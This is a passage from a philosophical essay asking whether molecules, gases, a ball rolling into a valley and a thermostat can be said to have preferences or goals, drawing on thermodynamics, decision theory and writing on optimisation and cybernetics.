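Ortega and Braun reasoned in the other direction, from physics to people. They described a decision-maker with limited resources as a kind of thermodynamic machine, with energy representing utility. A gas is a good model of a chooser, but that doesn't make it one, just as using water pipes to model electric circuits doesn't make the pipes electrical. β is also not a temperature in the ordinary sense, since the tea drinker's brain stays near 310 kelvin whether she chooses carefully or carelessly.

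Ortega and Braun also saw a problem with supposing that a decision-maker carries out this calculation. Finding the best balance between utility and effort is harder than finding the best option, so trying to save effort this way would take more effort. They concluded that a decision-maker with limited resources must not reason about those limits. She searches at random until her time runs out, and an observer then works out the probabilities. In their example, someone draws repeatedly from an urn of numbered balls and keeps track of the highest number so far. If the numbers run from one to ten and are equally common, her chance of ending with a ten is 10% after one draw, 65% after ten and 96% after thirty. The number of draws corresponds to β. She never works out a free energy, so even in their account of choice, the free energy is an observer's description.

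The person at the urn compares each new ball with the best one so far and keeps the higher, which the molecule does not do. Of a thousand two-shaped molecules, about 881 are relaxed and 119 strained at any moment. If one in ten of the strained molecules relaxes in a given microsecond, then about twelve relax, while about twelve of the relaxed ones become strained. A molecule that reaches the lower-energy state therefore does not stay there for good. Most molecules are relaxed at any moment because a relaxed molecule is less likely to be knocked into the strained state than a strained one is to relax, and this explanation does not require a molecule to compare the two states.

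Many other processes also produce the formula. Ortega and Braun mention two. One is a chooser who takes whichever option seems best at the moment, and whose sense of each option's value fluctuates in a particular way. The other is a random walk that ends when it reaches one of two boundaries. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) adds a derivation from axioms about consistent choice, and takes the agreement between such different arguments as evidence that the formula is structurally important. That may be so, but the agreement also weakens any inference from the formula to the process that produced it. If we know only that a thing follows the formula, we can't tell whether it compares options, drifts towards a boundary or is a molecule in a liquid.

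Molecules fit the formula better than people do, so if fitting it were the mark of a preference, molecules would show preferences more clearly than people. The formula implies that the odds between two options stay the same when a third becomes available, and critics have attacked it on this point, as Ortega and Braun acknowledge. Suppose that a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the company then paints half its buses blue. If a modeller enters the blue bus as a new option, as good as the other two, the formula predicts that the commuter will now drive only a third of the time. Few commuters would drive less because of the paint. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) therefore treats the formula as one plausible model of noisy choice among several, and recommends richer ones. But when a molecule gains a third shape and the energies of the first two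 do not change, the odds between those two stay exactly the same.

### An ordering of states

Another argument for the molecule, or at least for matter in bulk, uses the way economists construct utility, which they cannot observe, rather than probabilities of choice. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's ranking of outcomes and gambles is consistent in certain ways, some utility function reproduces it. To construct that function, an economist assigns utility 0 to a bad outcome and 1 to a good one. Anything in between has utility λ if the person is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble that yields the good outcome with probability λ and the bad one otherwise.

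*The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Lieb and Yngvason, 1999) constructs entropy in much the same way, starting from an ordering of states and without mentioning atoms, heat or temperature. A state Y is "adiabatically accessible" from a state X if someone can turn X into Y, gently or violently, while changing nothing else except the height of a weight. For example, a falling weight can drive a paddle that stirs cold water until it is warm, so warm water is accessible from cold. The reverse is impossible, because the heat removed from the water would have to go somewhere else.

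Lieb and Yngvason's axioms are easy to accept. For example, if Y is accessible from X and Z is accessible from Y, then Z is accessible from X. Accessibility also stays the same when the amount of everything is doubled or halved, and adding a speck of dust cannot make an impossible change possible. They also needed a condition they did not find obvious, which is that for any two states of a system, at least one is accessible from the other. Utility theory usually assumes that a person can rank any two outcomes, but Lieb and Yngvason spent much of their long paper deriving the matching condition from more physical premises. Together, the axioms and this condition imply that there is a function, entropy, that is higher for Y than for X exactly when one can go from X to Y but not back. As with utility, only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

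The method for finding entropy also has a counterpart in the gamble. If we assign entropy 0 to water at 0 °C and entropy 1 to the same amount of water at 100 °C, the entropy of that amount at 50 °C is the largest fraction of hot water that can be combined with cold water to produce it. Mixing equal parts works, but an engine makes it possible to start with a larger fraction of hot water. An engine running between 539 grams of hot water and 461 grams of cold can raise a weight, doing about 16 kilojoules of work, and leave the whole kilogram at 50 °C. No engine can do this with a larger fraction of hot water. The water at 50 °C therefore has an entropy of 0.54, just as an outcome has a utility of 0.54 if it is as good as a 54% chance of the best outcome.

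De Miguel, Mehta and colleagues (2001) called the similarity between the two problems "astonishing", and *Mixing, entropy and competition* (2013) remarks that physicists and economists had developed such methods for more than half a century without knowing of each other's work. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015) treats both theorems as closely related to a general result about which things can be converted into which others, and suggests that Lieb and Yngvason's might even follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Someone could then argue that economists credit a person with a utility function because her ranking satisfies the axioms, and that the states of water satisfy almost the same axioms, so water also has a utility function, which is entropy.

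The weak step is treating accessibility as the water's own ranking of its states. Warm water is accessible from cold, yet cold water in a sealed flask does not warm itself. The ordering describes what someone with a weight and some machinery can do to the water, not what the water does on its own. Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with a person who already ranks gambles, and their theorem only assigns numbers to that ranking. In Lieb and Yngvason's set-up, only the person using the machinery could have options to choose from.

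The theorem also does not determine which end of the scale is better. Marsland, Brown and Valente (2014), in *Ambiguities in order-theoretic formulations of thermodynamics*, point out that −S, which falls wherever S rises, represents the ordering just as well. Constantin Carathéodory, who founded this approach in 1909, had encountered a related ambiguity and held that resolving it required an experiment, though only one. An experiment can show that entropy rises as systems settle into equilibrium, but it takes a further judgement to call that rise an improvement.

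Lieb and Yngvason also state that atoms and molecules are too small for their theory, which applies to matter in bulk. So whatever their theorem shows about a litre of water, it gives no ranking for a single molecule. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) warns that even Boltzmann's statistical entropy may meet Lieb and Yngvason's conditions only approximately when the parts of a system are correlated. Samuelson would not take the comparison between economics and thermodynamics beyond their shared mathematics. In a 1960 passage that Smith and Foley (2008) reproduce, he asked why utility should be "literally identified with entropy, energy, or anything else", and added that failing to identify them was no reason to deny that the two theories have the same form.

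### What the proportions leave open

Suppose the molecule that is relaxed 88% of the time does prefer the relaxed shape. We could not infer from that figure how strongly it prefers it, because doubling both the energy gap and the temperature also gives 88%. The figure fits both a weak preference that the molecule follows reliably and a strong one that it follows erratically. People who study choice have the same problem. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that an observer cannot distinguish a highly rational player with little at stake from a highly irrational player with a great deal at stake. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* states the general rule that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of utility. Ortega and Braun proved a similar result for choosers with habits, showing that some utility function yields the same probabilities whatever value of β one assumes.

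*Multinomial logit*, a lecture on travel choices from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, warns that a quantity may exist even if the data cannot identify it. Such a quantity clearly exists for the molecule, because a chemist can find the energy gap from the light the molecule absorbs, and the temperature from a thermometer, without counting how many molecules are relaxed. There is no such instrument for the tea drinker that everyone accepts. Energy is therefore better defined than utility, and a physicist who says that the strained shape has more energy is not projecting anything. But these measurements give no reason to call the energy gap a preference.

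The proportions can also mislead about which state the molecule would prefer. Suppose it can be strained in three ways, each with an energy 2kT above that of the relaxed shape. Each strained state is still 0.135 times as probable as the relaxed one, but because there are three, the molecule is relaxed only 71% of the time. An observer who counted the three strained states as one would put the gap at 0.90kT instead of 2kT. With eight ways of being strained, the molecule would be relaxed only 48% of the time, and the same observer would conclude that it slightly prefers high energy, even though the energies haven't changed. Similarly, a diner who orders the only fish on the menu half the time, and one of eight meat dishes the other half, may like the fish much better than any of the meat dishes.

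Chemists account for this with free energy. If a molecule can take the strained shape in three ways of equal energy, that shape has an entropy of k ln 3, which lowers its free energy by 1.10kT and reduces the gap from 2kT to 0.90kT. With eight ways, the strained shape has the higher energy but the lower free energy. This is roughly why a protein unfolds when heated, since it has vastly more ways of being unfolded than folded. The claim that molecules prefer low energy does not by itself explain this unfolding. Saying instead that they prefer low free energy makes the mere number of available states part of the preference.

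The chemist needs measurements at two temperatures to separate the contributions of energy and number of states. If she halves the temperature, a molecule with three strained states, each 2kT above the relaxed one (where T is the original temperature), will be relaxed 95% of the time. A molecule with a single strained state 0.90kT above the relaxed one will be relaxed 86% of the time. Once she has worked out the energy and the number of states, she can predict the proportions at any temperature, provided neither changes. Saying that the molecule "prefers" the relaxed state would not improve her predictions.

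### What the surroundings contribute

The factor exp(−E/kT) comes from the liquid around the molecule. The liquid can hold its energy in an enormous number of arrangements, W, and its entropy is k ln W. If the molecule takes an energy E from the liquid, the liquid's entropy falls by E/T, so W is multiplied by exp(−E/kT). With a gap of 2kT, the liquid has 7.4 times as many arrangements when the molecule is relaxed as when it is strained. If every arrangement of the liquid and molecule together is equally probable, the molecule will be relaxed 7.4 times as often as it is strained, or 88% of the time. The molecule seems to prefer low energy because the liquid has more possible arrangements when it holds more of the energy.

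The tendency disappears without the liquid. If a thousand such molecules can store energy only by being strained, and 300 are strained when they are sealed in a perfect thermos flask, 300 will be strained a year later, although energy may pass from one molecule to another. Contact with a liquid at the original temperature reduces the number to about 119, and moving the molecules to a liquid at twice that temperature then raises it to about 269. The molecules and their energy levels are the same in all three cases, but their total energy falls in the first liquid, rises in the second and stays constant in the flask.

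Thermodynamics has several potentials because the quantity a gas minimises depends on what the gas is in contact with. An isolated gas settles where its entropy is greatest, whereas one at fixed temperature settles where its Helmholtz free energy, F, or its Gibbs free energy is least. These are the same law applied to different boundary conditions. If a gas in a rigid container takes up an energy ΔU from surroundings at temperature T, its own entropy changes by ΔS and that of the surroundings by −ΔU/T. The total change is ΔS − ΔU/T, which equals −ΔF/T, so the total entropy rises when F falls. F looks like a property of the gas because physicists write the surroundings' share of the entropy change in terms of the gas's energy and the temperature.

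Even when the boundary conditions are fixed, the choice of quantity is partly a matter of taste. Jaynes (1992) notes in *The Gibbs Paradox* that J. Willard Gibbs, who founded chemical thermodynamics, could derive his results from a maximum of entropy or, after a mathematical transformation, from a minimum of free energy. Chemists like the free-energy version because it is convenient. Jaynes attributed such leanings to training. Most people find it obvious that a round drop of liquid has less energy than any other shape with the same entropy, but few find it obvious that it has more entropy than any other shape with the same energy, even though both statements describe the same drop. If one person says that the drop wants to shed energy and another says that it wants to gain entropy, no observation can decide between them.

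Someone who thinks the molecule has preferences could reply that people's behaviour depends on their surroundings too. A shopper buys less coffee when the price goes up, but economists still attribute the taste for coffee to her, and say that her circumstances have changed while her tastes have not. The molecule's energy levels could correspond to her tastes, and the liquid to her circumstances. This proposal is better than one based on free energy, because the energy levels do belong to the molecule and exist even when it is alone. An experimenter can even seem to change the molecule's tastes. A strong enough electric field could give the strained shape the lower energy, and the molecule would then spend most of its time in that shape.

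But the field changes the energies themselves. Unlike a route planner, a molecule has no stored record of them that someone could alter separately or that could be out of date. Its energy levels affect how much time it spends in each shape because they fix how much energy the liquid gives up, not because the molecule consults them. In the terms set out earlier, its behaviour fits a ranking but isn't guided by one.

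### Two kinds of argon

A gas's surroundings are physical, so the dependence of its free energy on them does not make free energy depend on the observer. Jaynes argued that free energy also depends on which features of the gas the observer has chosen to measure and control. If someone removes a partition between two different gases at the same temperature and pressure, the gases mix and the entropy rises. If the same gas is on both sides, it mixes just as thoroughly, but the entropy does not rise, because putting the partition back restores everything that anyone had measured.

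Jaynes asked his readers to imagine two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, that differ only in that A2 dissolves in whifnium, an undiscovered metal. A chemist today unknowingly has a mole of pure A1 on one side of a partition and a mole of pure A2 on the other. She removes the partition, notices no change and correctly records that the free energy has stayed the same. A century later, a chemist who has whifnium repeats the experiment, knowing that the gases differ. For her, the entropy rises by 2R ln 2, where R is the gas constant, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin. The energy of the gas does not change, so at 298 kelvin its free energy falls by the temperature times that amount, about 3.4 kilojoules. Every atom might follow the same path in both experiments.

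Jaynes said that neither chemist is wrong. On his account, entropy belongs to the class of microscopic arrangements that share the values of whatever quantities an experimenter has chosen to track, not to the one arrangement the atoms are actually in. The two chemists place the same arrangement in different classes, so they assign different entropies. He therefore called entropy "anthropomorphic" and contrasted it with energy, which he regarded as a physically real property of the atoms. McGlynn (2025) restates the argument for physics teachers and finds it largely forgotten.

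One might object that A1 and A2 were different all along, so the free energy really fell by 3.4 kilojoules in the first experiment and the chemist simply did not know it. Jaynes replied that A2 might itself be a mixture of two kinds that only a third metal can separate, in which case the chemist with the whifnium also has the wrong figure, and so on without end. He assumed that a system always has more features than anyone controls. He may be wrong about that, since physicists may one day have found every difference between atoms. But his argument does not need the endless series. Even after whifnium is discovered, a chemist who doesn't use it can treat argon as one gas and still correctly predict every measurement that does not involve the metal. Jaynes compared the story to a real case, the discovery of isotopes, which left textbook writers confused about whether to count the entropy of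 mixing them.

This makes it hard to treat free energy as something argon tries to reduce. The first chemist calculates that mixing leaves the free energy unchanged, while the second calculates that it falls by 3.4 kilojoules. If that fall measured how far the argon had satisfied a preference, then whether the argon had a preference to satisfy would depend on which materials the laboratory had in stock.

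The second chemist can still collect her 3.4 kilojoules as work, so free energy is not merely a matter of opinion. She replaces the partition with a piston made of whifnium, which lets A2 through and holds A1 back. As A1 expands, it pushes the piston and does 1.7 kilojoules of work, drawing the energy as heat from the surroundings. A second piston, made of a metal that lets only A1 through, yields the other 1.7 kilojoules. Together they could lift a ten-kilogram weight by 35 metres. If the first chemist were watching, she would see the weight rise too, but she would think she was seeing a violation of the second law of thermodynamics, because as far as she could tell, heat had turned entirely into work while the argon stayed as it was.

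Once the experimenter has fixed her variables, the free energy has a definite value, and she can be wrong about it. Jaynes insisted on this against those who dismissed information as "subjective". He observed that the number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, though it depends on how much she knows about fish. Similarly, the work one can get out of the argon depends on which pistons one has, but it is still a fact about the gas, the pistons and the surroundings, whatever anyone thinks. Jaynes's charge of projection therefore does not apply to a chemist who says that the mixing lowers the free energy by 3.4 kilojoules, provided she says which gases she can tell apart. It would apply if she added that the argon mixed in order to lower it. When she removes the partition without using pistons, the atoms spread through the box because they are moving and nothing stops them, and they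 spread in the same way whichever figure she writes down.

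## Whether a ball rolling into a valley has a goal

If someone kicks a ball up the side of a grassy hollow, it rolls back, crosses the bottom a few times and comes to rest where it lay before. It would end up there from anywhere else in the hollow too. This makes it different from a planet, which stays in its new orbit after a push, and from a molecule in a warm liquid, which doesn't stay at the lowest point once it gets there. If recovering from disturbances is enough for a goal, the ball has one.

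### Systems that return

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) bases its definition of optimisation on this kind of recovery. One of its examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess x and repeatedly adjusting it slightly to reduce the error, (x² − 2)². If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A team building a house recovers in the same way. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it up again in the morning.

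Flint calls such things optimizing systems. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. Every basin has a boundary, and some numbers lie outside the program's. With the step size in the essay, overwriting the guess with −1 sends it to −1.41421, and overwriting it with 100 sends it towards infinity, although Flint writes that the program will recover from any number.

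By this definition a ball in a valley is an optimizing system, though a weak one. It recovers from changes to its position and speed, but not from being turned into a cube. If we add a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can recover from more. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it. But the robot also adds weaknesses, since a tiny change to its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint places the two systems on a continuous scale, based on how many kinds of disturbance a system can survive and how large they can be.

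A satellite doesn't qualify, because after a push it follows a different orbit. Flint later lists a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop to which a system returns, but the first verdict is right, because a satellite without thrusters doesn't return to its old orbit. A tree qualifies because it grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump. A bottle cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle but doesn't bring in molecules that start outside. Its target set is therefore no smaller than its basin, so Flint excludes it.

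### Whether an attractor is a goal

In a critical review printed with Flint's essay, the reviewer objects that mathematicians already call the target set an attractor. The reviewer adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a push will still tend towards the attractor. Flint had acknowledged that the two concepts are very close. Textbook examples of attractors include many systems that few people would say have goals. *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (2023) introduces attractors with a ball in a landscape of two wells, where the ball's starting point determines which well it settles in.

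Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, accepts that goals are attractors but adds that the system must be far from equilibrium, meaning it needs a continuing supply of energy to remain as it is. This excludes the ball, which needs no energy to stay at the bottom. But it seems to include a candle flame, which burns wax to keep its shape and recovers that shape after a gentle puff of air.

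Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that Heylighen's condition excludes too much. They studied Lenia, a computer simulation in which simple rules for updating a grid produce patterns that hold together as they move. They blocked regions of the grid so that no information from there reached a pattern, and started four kinds of pattern in ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions. Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from the blocked regions, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth died on contact. When a blocked region disturbs one of these patterns, the pattern may regain its shape but not its heading, and it usually ends up pointing away from the region. Lenia has no energy in the physical sense, so Heylighen's condition excludes it. Cool and colleagues suggest grading systems by the complexity of their attractors instead,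 on a single spectrum that includes the ball in a bowl.

Such a spectrum might measure how varied a system's recoveries are, and the Lenia patterns would rank well above the ball. That ranking would not show that anything in the patterns guides their recovery. Cool and colleagues say that the avoidance comes from the same dynamics that maintain the pattern's shape, with no explicit representation of danger. When a pattern dies, the grid goes blank and the same update rule continues to apply.

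The reviewer of Flint's essay thought the missing ingredient was learning. On this view, an agent can steer a whole class of worlds to a particular outcome without first knowing which of them it is in. If we leave learning out, the reviewer argued, we must count bacteria as optimising for infection and runaway global warming as optimising for heat. A ball also reaches the bottom of any valley without knowing which valley it is in, but the valley's shape determines where it stops. Suppose the task is to reach a red flag, which someone plants in a different spot in each of a hundred valleys. A capable robot looks for the flag and goes to it, even halfway up a slope. The ball reaches the flag only if it is at the bottom. Learning may still be too strict a condition for having a goal, since an animal that never learned anything might still be hungry.

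Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems, which includes a robot tasked with moving a ball but not a tree. The reviewer complained that Flint never explains the difference. The essay gives no definition, but it offers two clues. The first is that the part of the robot system that does the optimising can be separated from the thing it works on, whereas a tree has no such division. The second is that changing a few cells of the robot's memory can redirect it, but no microscopic change will make a ball rolling into a valley end up somewhere else, and giving a tree leaves of another shape would require altering the DNA in all its cells.

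Some people doubt that a tree optimises, because it has no central mind with intentions. Flint sees projection here too, saying that they expect such a mind only because they believe they have one themselves. This is a fair warning against denying that trees optimise, but it gives no reason to think that a tree or a ball intends anything.

### What the grass absorbs

The ball comes to rest only because friction carries its energy away. If a half-kilogram ball starts one metre above the valley floor, the grass and the air gain about 5 joules of heat.

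The grass and air also take information about where the ball started. Nobody can recover it from the ball at rest, but the basic laws of motion are reversible, so it must still exist somewhere. It goes into slight differences in how the molecules of the grass and air are moving. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that every goal-directed system passes such information to something outside its borders. If an observer counts the grass and air as part of the system, each starting arrangement still leads to a different final arrangement, so the number of possibilities has not fallen. Samengo concludes that observers produce goals by choosing where a system ends. In her example, a tiny demon guards a door between two chambers and lets gas molecules through in one direction only. If the observer leaves the demon out of the system, the gas seems to want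 to shrink.

This is a problem for Flint's definition, which requires a physically closed system so that nothing outside it can do the optimising. If one distinguishes every microscopic arrangement, no closed system goes from many configurations to few. The ball qualifies only if one counts its positions and ignores the grass. That is a sensible way to describe a ball, and once an observer has chosen it, anyone can check that the ball returns to the bottom. But Samengo applies the same argument to dogs and footballers, so it can't show that the ball lacks something they have. Reaching one end state from many starting states is therefore weak evidence of a goal, since an observer can make that pattern appear or disappear by redrawing the system's boundary.

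One also cannot exclude the ball from goal-directed systems merely because gravity acts on it from outside. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* contrasts a goal-directed system with a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows it, because a goal-directed system chooses its direction or appears to. But gravity is an outside influence only if the system is the ball alone. Flint's system includes the valley, and one could include the rest of Earth too.

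### Thirteen bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimisation that requires a ranking of the possible outcomes. If p is the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, the score is log₂(1/p) bits. A p of one in a million gives a score of about 20 bits.

Suppose the ball starts anywhere within 10 metres of the bottom and ends within 10 centimetres of it, and positions nearer the bottom rank higher. The final area is (0.1/10)², or one ten-thousandth, of the original, so the ball scores about 13 bits. A robot that starts in the same area and homes in on a radio beacon at the bottom with the same accuracy gets the same score. The score measures how far each narrows the possibilities, regardless of how it does so. Yudkowsky did not offer this measure as a test for minds, and reserved the word "intelligence" for optimisation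 that is efficient across many domains.

The ball's score also depends on things outside the ball. In a hollow ten times as wide, the same ball would score 20 bits. If the observer ranks the rim above the bottom, it scores almost exactly zero. The score also depends on what the observer expected. *Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of space probes that land on a planet hidden by fog and roll together into clusters, which is surprising until we learn that the planet is covered in craters. Likewise, someone who knows the shape of the hollow is nearly certain the ball will end at the bottom, and relative to that expectation its score is close to zero. The same essay counts balls that roll into basins as optimisers but not as agents, and it avoids calling the ranking a preference because that would suggest an agent with the ranking in its mind.

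Another possible baseline is what would have happened if the agent had not acted. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* mentions this as one reading of the default in such measures. An engineer can determine this baseline for the robot by switching it off, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a ball not to act.

Yudkowsky also considered when it is worth describing something as having aims. If a coin always comes up heads, we gain nothing by saying that it wants to. Talk of aims is useful when we can predict a narrow result but not the steps towards it, and when no better description is available. A ball in a hollow full of stones seems to meet the first condition, since we can predict roughly where it will stop but not how it will bounce. It fails the second, because we can predict where it will stop from the fact that it rolls downhill and loses energy to the ground, even if someone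 digs the hollow deeper on one side. Yudkowsky called the second condition epistemic, because a sufficiently powerful mind might predict human beings mechanically too. The condition therefore can't establish by itself whether the ball and the human differ in what they want.

### Bottle caps and livers

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan argued that one has to look inside a system to tell whether it optimises. He was worried about programs that optimise without their programmers' knowledge, and wanted to be able to detect this from their code. He rejected the idea that a thing optimises for a result if the result turns out much better than it would if the thing were absent or did something random. A bottle cap meets that condition, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is a rigid object that doesn't search for anything, and it was the designer who wanted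 the water to stay in.

Filan admitted that this example was not decisive, since Yudkowsky could answer that "rigid object" is the simpler description. Filan's own liver is harder to dismiss because it is too complex for a short mechanical description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would leave him with more money. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance, when its function is to detoxify chemicals and make proteins.

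Conversely, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* points out that some optimisers make no difference to the result. Suppose a robot carries the ball to the bottom while a second robot waits nearby, ready to take over if the first breaks down. The ball would have ended up in the same place without the first robot, but the first robot was still working to get it there.

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap but includes the ball, which searches no more than the cap does. The slope under the ball and its present motion determine how it moves next, and it never compares one place with another. Filan's example of a real optimisation algorithm was gradient ascent, which improves its score a little at each step. But melting ice also improves its score gradually, if the score is its free energy, so this can't be the whole difference. The source of the slope is a more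 promising difference. Flint's program calculates its slope from a formula in its memory, and changing the 2 in that formula to a 3 makes the program go to 1.732 instead, whereas the ball moves down the slope of the ground itself. In a later review of his own post, Filan still held that agency is a fact about how a system works, but he knew of no definition that captured it.

One of Filan's readers denied that there was any such fact, writing that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphise. The reader compared them to the bubbles in a pan of boiling water, which appear, travel, grow, split and die much as bacteria do, and stop seeming alive only because we know how they work. Filan answered that he could understand every physical detail of a machine running a certain well-known decision algorithm, and build one at will, and it would still seem to him to be optimising.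 The bubbles and the ball lose their apparent purpose once we know the physics, but if Filan is right, the machine does not, so calling something an optimiser need not reflect ignorance of how it works.

### Tilting the valley

Suppose the hollow is a smooth bowl, 10 metres from centre to rim and one metre deep, and an engineer tilts it by one degree. The lowest point moves by about 87 centimetres, and the ball comes to rest there. An observer who ranks positions by their distance from the old resting place will find that the ball's score has fallen from 13 bits to about 7, while one who ranks them by their distance from the new lowest point will find no fall. The two observers agree about where the ball is and how it got there, and nothing in the ball or the bowl makes either ranking the right one.

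A robot with the old position in its memory, like the spacecraft with its stored orbit, would push the ball 87 centimetres back up the slope. If its motor failed halfway, the robot would still have a record of where the ball should be. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also treat goals as a kind of attractor, but as temporary ones within an organism that has to keep itself going, and they base the norms that make error possible on that self-maintenance. The ball has no stored position and does not maintain itself. It lies as still in the new place as in the old one, and only someone who remembers the old place could say it had stopped in the wrong spot.

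## Whether a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees

Unlike the ball in the valley, a wall thermostat has a target that someone can change without changing anything else. In the old mechanical kind, a strip of two metals bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other. Turning the dial moves an electrical contact towards the strip or away from it. When the air cools enough, the strip touches the contact, and the current switches on the heater. When the air warms, the strip bends back and breaks the circuit. The strip is the sensor, and the position of the contact is the set point. The gap between them, or the pressure when they touch, depends on the difference between the strip's temperature and the dial setting, so it serves as an error signal.

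Suppose the heater supplies 3 kilowatts, comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21. The room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and warming it by one degree takes a megajoule. If it is 5 degrees outside, the heater runs for 22 minutes at a time and is off for 22 between runs. If the temperature outside falls to −5, it runs for 68 minutes and is off for 13. The room stays close to 20 degrees in both cases.

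A heater with no thermostat, running at a steady 1.5 kilowatts, would also bring the room to 20 degrees on the milder day. If someone opened a window for a while and then shut it, the room would return to 20, much as the ball returns to the bottom of the valley. On the colder day, though, the room would settle at 10 degrees, because the heater would not increase its output.

If it is −15 outside, the thermostat cannot keep this room at 20 degrees, because even a heater running constantly can only bring it to 15. The strip stays pressed against the contact, and the current keeps flowing, for as long as the strip is colder than the dial setting. Unlike a planet, the thermostat therefore has an internal standard that it can fail to meet and a part that responds when it does.

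The figure of 20 comes from the thermostat's dial, not from the physics of the room. With the heater off and 5 degrees outside, the room would cool to 5, where its free energy is lowest. At 20 it has about 0.39 megajoules more free energy, and the heater burns fuel to keep it there. One can say that the system minimises (T − 20)², where T is the room's temperature, but the 20 in that formula still comes from the dial. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, McCulloch recalls that early students of such devices came to think that the information going round the circuit mattered, and that the energy did not.

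### Purpose as negative feedback

The proposal that such a loop amounts to a purpose came out of military research during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and a goal.

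Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called an object's active behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They held that all such behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which the object's present margin of error controls what it does next and restrains any movement that would overshoot. A torpedo that homes in on its target therefore has a purpose built into how it works. A clock is made for a purpose but has none built in, because its movement has no final condition. A gun has none built in either, because one can fire it at random.

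On this account, the torpedo's present error steers it, not the hit that hasn't happened yet, so the future doesn't have to cause anything. The idea also led Rosenblueth and his colleagues to suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. A light-seeking machine that corrects its course too strongly swings from side to side in growing arcs and misses. When a patient with a damaged cerebellum lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings in the same way until the water spills.

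"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, but the case fits the definition awkwardly because the strike is too fast for any report from the frog to correct it. The words "may be interpreted" also make the definition depend on an observer, and the paper admits that this is vague. It answers that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not an arbitrary interpretation, because a person who picks up a glass selects the purpose, and the muscles follow automatically. That is plausible for the person, but a torpedo doesn't select its target in this way, so the answer doesn't apply to machines.

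### Keeping the pendulum out

The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted a definition of goal-directed systems that would include thermostats and animals but exclude pendulums. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that Nagel required such a system to be plastic, meaning that it can reach its goal by different routes, and persistent, meaning that it adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. A mammal's kidneys and muscles keep its blood at about 90% water in this way. A room with a thermostat meets both conditions, but so do a marble in a bowl and a pendulum slowing to rest. Nagel admitted that nearly every process would count as goal-directed if these were the only conditions.

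He therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. When a pendulum is 10 degrees to one side, gravity pulls it back with a force equal to 17% of its weight, and the laws of nature allow no other value. But when a thermostat's wires are disconnected, the heater may be on or off at any temperature. Nagel made the same observation about a steam-engine governor that is not connected to its engine. In both devices, the correction depends on the error because the parts are connected, and no law of nature by itself requires it to.

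Bedau tried several readings of this condition and rejected them all. Two independent variables govern a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature. If the bob is steel and a magnet sits underneath, two independent forces return it to the bottom. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. In a later version, Nagel required the system's own structure to bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. But a marble's return to the middle of a bowl also depends on the bowl's structure, since the marble would not return if the bowl were shattered.

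These examples leave one difference between a thermostat and a marble in a bowl. In the thermostat, one part measures the temperature, another heats the room, and a signal connects them. If the wire carrying the signal is cut, the strip still bends and the heater still heats. A bowl has no such connection, because nothing in it measures how far the marble is from the bottom. A definition of goal-directedness that required an error signal would exclude Bedau's pendulums, however many magnets one added. But it would depend on the system's internal structure, and Nagel had wanted to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone.

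Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, concludes that attempts like Nagel's have probably failed. A system's behaviour doesn't settle which goal it has, and a system can pursue a goal that no longer exists, like a salmon returning to a stream that has dried up. Okasha thinks that goal-directed systems may share an internal feature, most plausibly a state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. If they don't, then on Okasha's view people are projecting goals onto a mixed set of processes that remind them of someone trying to do something. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalled that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and left open whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis.

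### Three beliefs

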